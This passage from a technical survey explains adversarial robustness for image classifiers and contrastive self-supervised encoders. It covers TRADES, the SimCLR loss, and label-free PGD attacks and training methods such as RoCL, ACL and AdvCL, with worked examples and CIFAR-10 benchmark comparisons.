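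The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the original image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the second term is small when the network gives nearly the same output everywhere in the ball. The number β weights the second term. The label y appears only in the first term, so the attack inside TRADES doesn't need a label. It searches for the image whose output differs most from the original's.

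On RobustBench, the TRADES model has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%, so the TRADES model is about two points lower on clean accuracy and nine points higher on robust accuracy. (TRADES uses ε = 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.) The TRADES model misclassifies about 15% of the test images without an attack and about another 32% under attack.

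### The best results so far

The basic method is still the same. The ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) had been trained with three-step PGD at 4/255 and tested with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Most progress has come from larger networks, more data and refinements to training.

In July 2026 Bunzel collected all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench and compared them with ordinary classifiers. These were the most robust for each dataset:

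| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, is added to a network that has already had adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. All three records date from 2024, and Bunzel notes that RobustBench had no newer model. The leaderboard therefore shows no progress in 2025 or the first half of 2026, though researchers may have stopped submitting to it. The best CIFAR-10 figure rose 22 points in about three years, from Mądry and colleagues'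 44.04% to 65.87% in late 2020, and then took about four years to rise another nine.

Extra training images greatly improve accuracy. Of two WideResNet-70-16 models on RobustBench from October 2020, the one trained with extra data had 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy, and the one without had 85.29% and 57.14%. Bunzel found extra data in 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 entries but in only one of the 30 ImageNet entries.

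Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is less certain because, for more than half of those models, Bunzel had no published result for the exact architecture and used the result for a related one. AutoAttack still finds an adversarial example for about one in five of the clean images that the best CIFAR-10 model classifies correctly.

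## What replaces the label when the loss is contrastive?

The attacks described so far need a classifier with a fixed list of classes, and nearly all of them also need the correct label. The attack inside TRADES doesn't use the label, but it still compares two sets of class probabilities. An encoder trained on unlabelled images has no classes. It outputs a vector that is meaningful only in relation to the vectors of other images. Finding the worst image in B(x, ε) therefore requires another way to score the candidates. The most common is the *contrastive loss*, which is also used to train many of these encoders.

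### How an encoder learns without labels

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the training method that most contrastive attacks build on. One round of SimCLR training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of N images at random, without labels.
2. Make two *views* of each image by cropping a random part, resizing it, changing the colours and blurring the result.
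3. Pass each of the 2N views through the encoder to get a representation, h. A small extra network, the *projection head*, then turns h into a shorter vector, z.
4. Compare each view's z with the z of every other view in the batch. The other view of the same image is its *positive*, and the remaining 2(N − 1) views are its *negatives*.
5. Adjust the weights so that each z moves closer to its positive and further from its negatives.

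Chen and colleagues normally used batches of 4,096 images, so each view had one positive and 8,190 negatives. After training, they discarded the projection head and kept the encoder. To test its representations, they froze the encoder and used labelled images to train a linear classifier on top of it, called a linear probe. With this probe, their best encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, as good as a standard ResNet-50 network trained with labels from the start.

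The colour changes in stage 2 are important because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Without these changes, a network could match the crops by colour alone and learn nothing about what they show.

SimCLR measures closeness by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The view whose loss we are computing is the *anchor*. If its similarity to the positive is s₊ and its similarities to the m negatives are s₁ to s_m, the loss is

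L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_m/τ)) ]

The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so the loss is low when the anchor is much more similar to its positive than to anything else. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, and InfoNCE is a common name for losses of this form.

τ (tau) is the *temperature*, which sets how much a difference in similarity counts. If the positive has similarity 0.9 and a negative has similarity 0.2, the positive's term is about four times as large as the negative's at τ = 0.5, and about 1,100 times as large at τ = 0.1. At low temperatures, the loss therefore depends mostly on the positive and the few closest negatives.

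### The attacker's objective

Here are the two searches side by side, with f(x) now standing for the vector that enters the loss:

With a label: max over x + δ ∈ B(x, ε) of L(f(x + δ), y)

With a contrastive loss: max over x + δ ∈ B(x, ε) of L(f(x + δ), f(x₊), {f(x₁), …, f(x_m)})

A contrastive loss compares the perturbed image's representation with those of other data, the positive x₊ and the negatives x₁ to x_m, instead of using a label. The ε-ball is the same as in the attack with class labels.

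In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) wrote the class-label and contrastive attacks as PGD, with update rules that differ only in the loss. The contrastive attack needs no labels. The attacker can make the positive by cropping and recolouring x, and use any other images as negatives.

### A worked example

Suppose an anchor has one positive and two negatives, and τ = 0.5, the value *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses in its SimCLR experiments. The attacker moves the anchor's vector away from the positive and towards the first negative. We then keep the attacked image unchanged and replace the first negative with a different image.

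| | Similarity to positive | To negative 1 | To negative 2 | Positive's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Attacked image | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 26% | 1.36 |
| Attacked image, negative 1 swapped | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.63 |

In the second row, the anchor is closest to the wrong picture, so the attack seems to have worked. In the third row, it is closest to its own positive again, and the loss has fallen by more than half. Checking the attacked image against a class label would have given the same result in both rows, but with a contrastive loss the result depends on which other pictures are in the batch.

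According to the gradient that Chen and colleagues give for this loss, the attack pushes the anchor's vector away from the positive and towards each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the total. For the original image, the shares of the two negatives are 17% and 14%, so at first the attack pushes the anchor towards them about equally. By the second row, the shares are 57% and 17%. As the anchor gets closer to a negative, that negative's share grows, so the attack pushes the anchor towards it more strongly.

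Real batches are much larger. If an anchor has 8,190 negatives, all at similarity 0, its loss at τ = 0.5 is 7.21 when the positive is at 0.9, and 8.41 when an attack has pushed the positive down to 0.3. With two negatives, the loss can't exceed 4.70, so loss values from different batch sizes aren't comparable. A single close negative also matters much less in a large batch. Moving one of the 8,190 from 0 to 0.7 raises its term from 1 to about 4, in a total of over 8,000. At τ = 0.1, its term would rise to about 1,100, which is enough to affect the attack's direction.

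### Every image is its own class

The contrastive loss looks unlike anything a classifier uses, but Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, showed that it is ordinary cross-entropy with different classes. The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class k, and the logit for that class is the dot product w_k · f(x). Cross-entropy for the correct class i is then

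−log [ exp(w_i · f(x)) / (exp(w_1 · f(x)) + … + exp(w_B · f(x))) ]

Now take a batch of B images with two views each. Let x_i be the first view of image i, let x′_k be the second view of image k, and set

w_k = f(x′_k)/τ

If the vectors have length 1, the dot product w_k · f(x_i) is the cosine similarity of x_i and x′_k divided by τ. Putting these weights into the cross-entropy formula gives the contrastive loss, with "image i" as the correct class. (This version has one negative for each other image, and SimCLR has two, but the argument is the same.)

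| | Labelled classifier | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | dog, truck, and so on | one for each image in the batch |
| Correct class for x_i | its label y | image i |
| Weights of a class | learned, then fixed | another view's representation, divided by τ |
| When the weights change | only if someone retrains the model | with every batch, and whenever someone alters one of the other images |

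Under a contrastive loss, a batch of 256 images defines a classifier with 256 classes, each containing one image. *SINCERE* (2023) points out that ordinary class labels, by contrast, are not unique to each image.

*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* reaches a similar result by starting from a supervised objective and deriving a loss of nearly the same form as SimCLR's. The derived loss leaves the positive's term out of the denominator. This omission affects training, but it doesn't change which image in the ball is worst for a single anchor. If D is the loss without that term, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^D), which increases with D, so both losses rank the images in the same order.

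The identity also shows that there are two ways to attack. If the attacker changes the anchor, the input to this temporary classifier moves, as in a labelled attack. If the attacker changes the other images, the classifier's weights move, which in a labelled classifier would require tampering with the model itself. In the worked example, altering the first negative until its similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the anchor's loss from 0.37 to 0.56, even though the anchor is unchanged.

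### Attacks on one view, two views or a whole batch

Kim and colleagues keep the positive and the negatives fixed and run PGD on one view, the anchor, until the encoder confuses it with another image. They call this contrastive attack *instance-wise* because it targets the identity of a single image, or instance, rather than its class.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, also tried an attack on both views of an image at once. If v and v′ are the two views, the attacker solves

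max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(v + δ), f(v′ + δ′), negatives)

Each view has its own ε-ball, so the attacker can perturb both views to push their vectors apart. The best attack on two views is at least as strong as the best attack on one, because the attacker can set δ′ = 0. PGD only approximates either maximum, and Jiang and colleagues used just five steps to save training time.

Ho and Vasconcelos attack the whole batch. They keep an unchanged copy of every view as the input, and perturb a second copy, which supplies the weights:

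max over δ₁, …, δ_B of the sum over i of L(f(x_i), f(x_i + δ_i), {f(x_k + δ_k) for k ≠ i})

With a batch of 256, each δ_k enters 256 losses. The altered image is the positive in one of them and a negative in the other 255. The attack therefore moves each image away from its own original and towards the other 255 originals. The attack is easier with labels, because each image's loss depends only on its own δ, so the batch splits into 256 separate searches.

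Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, point out that Ho and Vasconcelos pair an image with its own perturbed copy and never use a second random view. The two copies are identical before the first step, so if the vectors have length 1, their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero. Ho and Vasconcelos mostly use FGSM, which takes only one step, so the other images alone determine the direction of that step.

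Ho and Vasconcelos found that their perturbations raised the contrastive loss on CIFAR-10 more than random noise of the same size did. The perturbations also raised the loss of a classifier built on the encoder, but cut its accuracy by only 20%, much less than labelled attacks usually do. They attribute the small drop to the weights, which change with every batch and so make the direction of the attack uncertain. That is plausible, but a one-step attack on a loss without class information might do little damage to class predictions anyway, and their comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Unlike Kim and Jiang, who wanted robustness, they wanted harder training examples in order to learn better representations.

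Their notation also needs a correction, because they limit the perturbation by ‖δ‖₂ < ε, an ℓ2 ball, but describe an ℓ∞ attack. Their step, ε sign(∇L), changes every pixel value by ε unless its gradient is exactly zero, so the step's ℓ2 length is ε√d. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, that is 1.66, about 55 times the stated limit. To meet an ℓ2 limit of 0.03, the step would have to shrink to about 0.0005 per pixel value, a seventh of the difference between adjacent 8-bit values.

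Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, divide all of these attacks into instance-wise and batch-wise. An instance-wise attack perturbs one input to raise any differentiable loss, and a batch-wise attack perturbs a set of inputs together. They count Jiang and colleagues' attack on both views as batch-wise, treating the two views as a very small batch. Labelled FGSM and PGD are instance-wise attacks whose loss includes a label.

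Some methods called adversarial don't attack images. Momentum Contrast (MoCo) takes its negatives from a stored queue of vectors from earlier batches. AdCo, a method described by Qi and Shah, treats such stored vectors as the adversary and moves them directly towards the current anchors. This takes less computation than attacking the pixels, because each update needs one pass through the network instead of at least two. But the ε-ball on pixel changes doesn't apply, because AdCo changes vectors rather than pixels, and the resulting vector may not correspond to any real image.

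### Where the ball sits

Most contrastive attacks centre the ball on an augmented view, whereas labelled attacks usually centre it on the image the classifier would otherwise have received. Kim and colleagues write t(x) for a view of x, where t is the random augmentation, and project onto B(t(x), ε) rather than B(x, ε). They chose this to make the attacks more varied, since each new crop or colour change gives a new ball.

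| Attack | What changes | Centre of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | one view | that view |
| Jiang and colleagues, on two views | both views | each view has its own ball |
| Ho and Vasconcelos | a copy of every view in the batch | the view it copies |
| AdvCL (Fan and colleagues, 2021) | the stored image | the stored image |

The balls B(t(x), ε) and B(x, ε) may not overlap. Suppose the augmentation brightens an image by a fifth, so a stored value of 100 becomes 120. With ε = 8, the view's value can range from 112 to 128 and the stored value from 92 to 108.

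We could instead attack the stored image first and then apply the augmentation, but that doesn't give the same set of images either. Brightening by a fifth turns a change of 8 steps into 9.6, which is outside the view's ball. Cropping has the opposite effect. If the augmentation cuts a 16 × 16 piece from a CIFAR-10 image and enlarges it to 32 × 32, all 3,072 values of the view come from 768 stored values. An attacker who works on the view can choose 3,072 changes separately, and most of those patterns can't come from any change to the stored image. (A mirror flip is harmless, because it only rearranges the values.)

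Someone attacking a finished model alters the picture they submit, which the model doesn't normally crop or recolour at random. An encoder that resists attacks in the balls around many randomly cropped and recoloured views may well resist attacks around the stored image too, but that has to be tested separately. AdvCL avoids this mismatch by perturbing the stored image itself. Its loss treats four images as versions of the same picture: the perturbed image, two ordinary views, and a copy that keeps only the fine detail.

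### Negatives that belong to the same class

SimCLR treats every other image in the batch as a negative, regardless of what it shows, so two photographs of dogs are negatives of each other, and the loss goes down when the encoder separates them. A negative that shares the anchor's class is a *false negative*.

False negatives, which are negatives from the same class as the anchor, are common. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, about one negative in ten is false. On ImageNet the rate is about one in a thousand, but an anchor with 8,190 negatives still has about eight false ones. False negatives are also hard to find without labels. Huynh and Kornblith (2020), in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, developed ways to identify them with about 40% accuracy on ImageNet.

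False negatives can misdirect the attack. The gradient pulls the image hardest towards the closest negatives, and the closest negative to a dog is quite likely to be another dog. The attack may then use up its budget moving the image somewhere a classifier would still label it "dog".

False negatives may also leave the encoder easier to attack. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) argues that if all images repel each other, including those of the same class, training spreads them evenly over the space of representations. Classes would then lie close together, so a smaller change would take an image across the boundary between them.

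To test this, they trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with nearly the same augmentations and for the same 1,000 passes through the data, and then attacked the resulting classifiers with ordinary labelled attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| Labels, contrastive loss | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% |
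| No labels, contrastive loss | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% |

None of these networks had adversarial training, so a budget of a single 8-bit step is enough to break most of them. The network in the second row used labels to avoid false negatives. In its representations, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance between images of the same class, compared with only 1.19 times in the network without labels.

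The CIFAR-10 results fit the argument but don't prove it, because labels do more than remove false negatives. Better evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who closed up to 68% of the gap in robustness to supervised training by detecting and removing likely false negatives during label-free training. Their ImageNet results are mixed. At a tiny ε of 0.25/255, a ResNet-50 trained with BYOL, which uses no negatives, kept 17.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 16.2% for the supervised network and 4.4% for SimCLR. But on a vision transformer at 1/255, DINO, which also uses no negatives, kept only 14.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 27.5% for supervised training. False negatives are probably only part of the reason label-free encoders are fragile.

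Another approach is to leave the false negatives in the batch and correct for them on average. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, use a correction that needs only π, the chance that a random image shares the anchor's class. The images in a batch are a mixture of the two kinds, so

average over true negatives = (average over all images − π × average over same-class images) / (1 − π)

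If π = 0.1 and exp(s/τ) averages 1.5 over all images and 6 over same-class images, then it averages (1.5 − 0.6)/0.9 = 1.0 over the true negatives. The false negatives contributed 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 of the original 1.5, or 40%. Same-class images can't be identified without labels, so Yu and colleagues estimate the same-class average from other versions of the anchor, including attacked ones, and set π by hand.

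### A high loss and a wrong class

A successful contrastive attack moves an image's representation near those of other images, which Yu and colleagues call *identity confusion*. This is a mistake about identity, but not necessarily about class. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference without any attacker. When they used only one kind of augmentation, the network could match positive pairs almost perfectly, which is a test of identity, but its representations were poor for classification.

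Conversely, an attack that raises the loss only slightly can still change a linear probe's prediction. In the worked example, lowering the positive's similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.44. If the image was already close to the probe's boundary between cats and dogs, even this small shift in its embedding could change the prediction.

The projection head adds to the problem because SimCLR computes the loss on the head's output z, which has 128 numbers, while the probe uses its input h, which has 2,048. Around any given h, there are at least 1,920 independent directions in which a small change leaves z the same, to a first approximation. An attack that maximises the loss on z gets no information about those directions, although the probe may rely on them.

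Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that a labelled attack has a clear test of success, which is whether the predicted class changes. Without labels, it isn't clear how far a representation has to move for the attack to count as successful. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by training a linear probe on the finished encoder and counting its mistakes, so they need labels for the test even though they trained the encoder without any.

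### Contrastive losses that use labels

It is also possible to put the labels back and keep the contrastive form. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), by Khosla and colleagues, counts every image in the batch with the anchor's label as a positive, along with the anchor's own second view. With P for the set of positives, *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the loss, known as SupCon, as an average over them:

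L_sup = −(1/|P|) × sum over p in P of log [ exp(s_p) / sum over all other images j of exp(s_j) ]

Here s already includes the division by τ. An attacker who knows the labels can maximise this loss in the same ball. Other images of the anchor's class no longer count as negatives, but each one still lowers the others' fractions because it appears in their denominators. The result still depends on the batch, because the label only determines which images are positives and the loss compares the anchor with those particular images.

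Under SupCon, the attack in the worked example slightly lowers the loss if the anchor and the first "negative" are both dogs. The original image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the two dogs and 0.1 to the remaining picture, which gives a SupCon loss of 1.07. After the attack the similarities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.96. The same perturbation more than tripled the label-free loss. The SupCon loss falls because the perturbation moves the image towards another dog, which SupCon treats as a positive.

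## Does training on label-free attacks produce robust classifiers?

In 2020, Kim et al. and Jiang et al. both extended adversarial training to contrastive attacks, to make encoders robust without labels. Classifiers built on these encoders are fairly robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they keep roughly 40–50% accuracy under PGD, while classifiers built on ordinary encoders keep almost none. The 40–50% is close to what basic supervised adversarial training achieves but not clearly better, and the largest gains come when labels are scarce.

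### Two stages, two attacks

The first stage is *pre-training*. The researcher attacks unlabelled images by raising the contrastive loss, and adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on the attacked images. The second stage needs labels. As after SimCLR training, a linear classifier replaces the projection head, and the researcher trains in one of three ways:

- *Linear probe*: freeze the encoder and train the classifier on clean images.
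- *Adversarially trained probe*: freeze the encoder and train the classifier on images attacked with ordinary labelled PGD.
- *Adversarial fine-tuning*: train the whole network on such images.

The final test attacks the finished classifier using class labels. Only the linear probe measures the effect of pre-training alone. Adversarial fine-tuning is supervised adversarial training that starts from the pre-trained weights, so even a network that starts from random weights does well after it.

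The attack used in pre-training the encoder differs from the one used to test it. The pre-training attack usually moves a view's vector towards the vectors of other images in the batch, while the test attack moves the stored image's vector across a class boundary.

There is still a reason to expect some protection. A linear probe's score gap between classes a and b is (w_a − w_b)·h plus a constant, where h is the representation. If an attack moves h by Δh, the gap changes by at most

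‖w_a − w_b‖₂ × ‖Δh‖₂

If the gap is 3 and ‖w_a − w_b‖₂ is 2, the attacker must move h by at least 1.5 to change the prediction from a to b. If h moves by less than this everywhere in the ball, no attack within the ball can cause that error, with or without labels. Contrastive pre-training encourages h to move less but does not guarantee this bound, because the loss measures only angles between the projection head's outputs, and only at the images PGD finds.

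### RoCL

Kim and colleagues call their method Robust Contrastive Learning, or RoCL. It takes two views of each image, v and v′, and attacks v with seven PGD steps to get a third, a. The training loss is

L(v; v′ and a) + λ L(a; v′)

The positives come after the semicolon. L(v; v′ and a) treats the attacked view as an extra positive. L(a; v′) makes it the anchor, but with λ = 1/256 this hardly counts. With two positives, the formula adds their exponentials:

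−log [ (exp(s(v, v′)/τ) + exp(s(v, a)/τ)) / (the same sum + the negatives' terms) ]

As written, the loss pulls v towards each positive in proportion to that positive's exponential, so the more damage an attack does, the less this term does to repair it. Suppose v′ has similarity 0.9 to v and the attack has reduced the attacked view a's similarity to 0.3. At τ = 0.5, v′ gets 77% of the pull and a gets only 23%.

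These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, under 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy, no attacks | 92.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Labels, supervised contrastive loss, no attacks | 94.05% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| SimCLR, no attacks | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| RoCL, linear probe | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| RoCL, adversarially trained probe | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% |
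| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% |

Adding labels to the contrastive loss gives no robustness at this budget without attacks on the training images. RoCL attacks those images without using labels and reaches 40.27% accuracy under attack. Training the probe adversarially adds another seven points without changing the encoder. The encoder must therefore already have contained features that resist attack, and the ordinary probe must have relied partly on weaker ones.

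Kim and colleagues conclude that RoCL with an adversarially trained probe outperforms supervised adversarial training and is comparable to TRADES. That depends a lot on the baselines. On the larger ResNet-50, their own figures put supervised adversarial training ahead, at 46.76% to 45.33%, and TRADES further ahead at 53.49%. Two years later Yu and colleagues published their own comparison on ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

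| Training | Kim and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL, linear probe | 83.71 / 40.27 | 83.84 / 38.98 |
| RoCL, adversarially trained probe | 80.43 / 47.69 | 79.23 / 47.82 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63 / 44.50 | 78.99 / 47.41 |
| TRADES | 77.03 / 48.01 | 81.00 / 53.27 |

RoCL's figures barely differ between the two comparisons, but TRADES is five points more robust in the later one, which puts it clearly ahead. On CIFAR-100, the two papers rank the methods in opposite orders. Kim and colleagues report 26.27% for RoCL with the adversarially trained probe and 17.94% for TRADES, while Yu and colleagues report 25.84% and 28.43%. A supervised baseline can evidently vary by five or ten points with the details of training, which is more than most of the improvements that papers on this subject report.

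### Which loss should the attack raise?

Kim and colleagues also changed the loss inside RoCL's attack:

| What the attack raises | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| Squared error between the two vectors | 88.35% | 40.12% |
| Manhattan distance (sum of absolute differences) | 84.40% | 21.05% |
| Cosine distance | 73.49% | 9.30% |

The squared-error attack ignores the negatives and pushes the vector away from its positive. Training on it gives almost the same robust accuracy as training on the contrastive attack, and 4.6 points more clean accuracy, so an attack doesn't need negatives to be useful for training.

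The cosine result is odd. The contrastive loss also uses cosine similarity, so a cosine attack leaves out only the negatives, and the squared-error attack leaves those out too. Squared error also depends on the vectors' lengths, which might matter, but with one figure per loss, it's hard to tell a real effect from an unlucky run.

### ACL and its two sets of statistics

Jiang and colleagues tried three versions of their method, Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL), which differ in the pairs of views that the encoder learns to match. They pre-trained each ResNet-18 for 1,000 *epochs* (passes through the training images), then fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 with all the labels and the TRADES loss:

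| Pre-training | Pairs of views | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR | clean with clean | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| ACL, adversarial-to-adversarial | attacked with attacked | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| ACL, adversarial-to-standard | attacked with clean | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| ACL, dual stream | one clean pair and one attacked pair | 82.19% | 52.82% |

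Most of the robustness comes from fine-tuning, which reaches 49.36% robust accuracy even when it starts from random weights. SimCLR pre-training adds 0.6 points, and dual-stream ACL adds 3.5. The dual-stream gain is larger on CIFAR-100, from 23.07% to 28.33%, and smaller on CIFAR-10 with the larger WideResNet-34-10, from 55.46% to 56.72%. Jiang and colleagues think that training only on attacked pairs is too hard for the encoder and makes its features worse, which would explain why the version trained that way has the lowest clean accuracy.

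A ResNet uses *batch normalisation*, which rescales each internal feature according to its average and spread. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so when Jiang and colleagues train on both, they keep a separate set of normalisation parameters for each and share all the other weights. With only one set, the dual-stream network's robust accuracy drops from 52.82% to 40.10%, and its clean accuracy from 82.19% to 73.15%.

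They also froze the dual-stream encoder and trained probes on it with each set in turn:

| Normalisation set | Images used to train the probe | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 91.02% | 0.20% |
| Clean | attacked | 82.63% | 0.28% |
| Attacked | clean | 79.76% | 30.31% |
| Attacked | attacked | 74.22% | 44.22% |

The other encoder weights are identical in all four rows. With the clean set, the encoder is about as accurate as SimCLR and just as fragile, while the attacked set makes it fairly robust but much less accurate. Whoever deploys the encoder has to choose one set, so it can't achieve both the 91% and the 44%.

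### Attacks as harder exercises

Ho and Vasconcelos designed their method, CLAE, to improve representations rather than robustness. It adds the loss on attacked copies to the ordinary contrastive loss, and it too normalises clean and attacked images separately.

The gains are mostly small. With SimCLR and a budget of 0.03, a linear classifier's clean accuracy rose from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.11% to 41.62% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it went from 83.27% to 83.32%, well within the variation between runs. Encoders were also trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. The encoder trained with attacks did better on seven and tied on the eighth.

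The attacks helped large networks most. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-101 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to five points with CLAE, and by at most one point without it. CLAE also made large batches less important. With it, batches of 64 images gave about the same accuracy (54%) as batches of 256 did without attacks.

RoCL's clean accuracy is 7.5 points below SimCLR's, whereas CLAE's is slightly above it. The ACL results suggest that separate normalisation explains much of this difference. CLAE's attacks are also weaker, usually a single FGSM step.

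### When labels are scarce

The strongest case for label-free pre-training comes from Jiang and colleagues' experiments with few labels. They used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but only some of the labels:

1. Pre-train the encoder on all the images with ACL.
2. Train a copy on the labelled images, without attacks, and use it to guess labels for the rest. These guesses are *pseudo-labels*.
3. Go back to the pre-trained encoder and adversarially train it on all the images, with real labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

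They compared ACL with Selfie, an earlier pre-training method, and with UAT++, a similar procedure without pre-training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then PGD accuracy:

| Pre-training | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (UAT++) | 70.79 / 50.43 | 41.88 / 30.46 |
| Selfie | 72.16 / 50.37 | 53.54 / 37.75 |
| ACL, dual stream | 76.66 / 51.09 | 75.66 / 50.67 |

Pre-training hardly changes robust accuracy with 5,000 labels, but adds 20 points with 500 (about 50 per class). The pre-trained network with 500 labels is slightly more robust than the one that started from random weights and had every label (49.36%), though its clean accuracy is four points lower.

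The difference comes largely from the pseudo-labels. With 1% of the labels, 86.73% of the pseudo-labels were correct after ACL pre-training, compared with 46.75% after Selfie and 37.67% without pre-training. But labeling clean images is an ordinary classification task, and plain SimCLR also learns well from few labels. The comparison doesn't include SimCLR, so most of the gain could come from contrastive learning rather than the attacks.

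### Later methods

AdvCL, the 2021 method by Fan and colleagues, adds the set of four versions of each picture and a second set of pseudo-labels to the basic recipe. Qi and Shah describe how the pseudo-labels are made and used. A clustering algorithm sorts the unlabelled images into groups, and AdvCL treats the group numbers as true labels for ordinary adversarial training. This brings back attacks on classes without requiring a person to name them.

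Yu and colleagues changed the loss instead. Identity confusion is a problem during training too. If the loss treats the attacked copy as a normal positive, it pulls the clean image towards the images that the copy now resembles, while the negatives push it away from them. Yu and colleagues have two remedies, which work together:

- They make the pull one-sided. A setting α controls how far the clean vector moves towards the attacked one, and at α = 0.5 both move equally. Values somewhat below 0.5 worked best. At α = 1 only the clean vectors moved, and the encoder ended up giving every image the same representation.
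- They increase the weight of a negative pair when its two images have similar vectors. This pushes an attacked copy hardest away from the images it resembles. They also apply their correction for false negatives, because otherwise the extra weight would separate images of the same class.

With both changes, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose for RoCL and for AdvCL. The figures are for 20-step PGD:

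| Encoder | Linear probe | Adversarially trained probe | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 38.98% | 47.82% | 50.54% |
| RoCL, new loss | 42.96% | 50.90% | 52.95% |
| AdvCL | 51.00% | 52.38% | 53.35% |
| AdvCL, new loss | 52.65% | 53.19% | 53.74% |

TRADES, which uses labels throughout training, reached 53.27% in the same comparison. With only a linear probe trained on clean images, AdvCL with the new loss came within a point of that figure. The probe's roughly 5,000 weights are the only ones trained with labels. Fine-tuning the whole network on labelled attacks added only one point.

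Yu and colleagues also tried a simpler version without pseudo-labels, using two clean views and an attacked copy of the original image. It reached 50.27%, eleven points more than RoCL. Perturbing the original image rather than an augmented view, as AdvCL also does, may help, but this is only a plausible guess because other settings differ too.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou, 2022) introduces SwARo, which also uses clustering to guide the attack. SwARo pairs each image with a random other one, and the attack moves the image towards its partner if they belong to different clusters and away from it if they share one. With a linear probe, SwARo has higher clean accuracy than RoCL (87.38% against 83.71%) but lower PGD accuracy (37.33% against 40.27%). When Wahed and colleagues raised the share of batches with cluster-guided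 attacks from 10% to 90%, clean accuracy rose from 84.11% to 89.13% and PGD accuracy fell from 39.58% to 35.95%. SwARo therefore looks more like another point on the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than an improvement in robustness.

### How strong were the tests?

These comparisons rest mainly on PGD, usually with about 20 steps. More steps make little difference for RoCL, at least, whose accuracy falls only from 40.27% at 20 steps to 39.74% at 100. Kim and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it left RoCL with 77.35% accuracy, almost twice as much as PGD did, so it is too weak to check the PGD results.

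AutoAttack would be a much better check. For Mądry and colleagues' network, it gave a measured accuracy only about two points below the 20-step PGD figure. If contrastive encoders behave similarly, RoCL's accuracy would stay somewhere in the high thirties, which would still be real robustness. A lead of one or two points between methods is less certain, because a stronger attack could easily reverse it.

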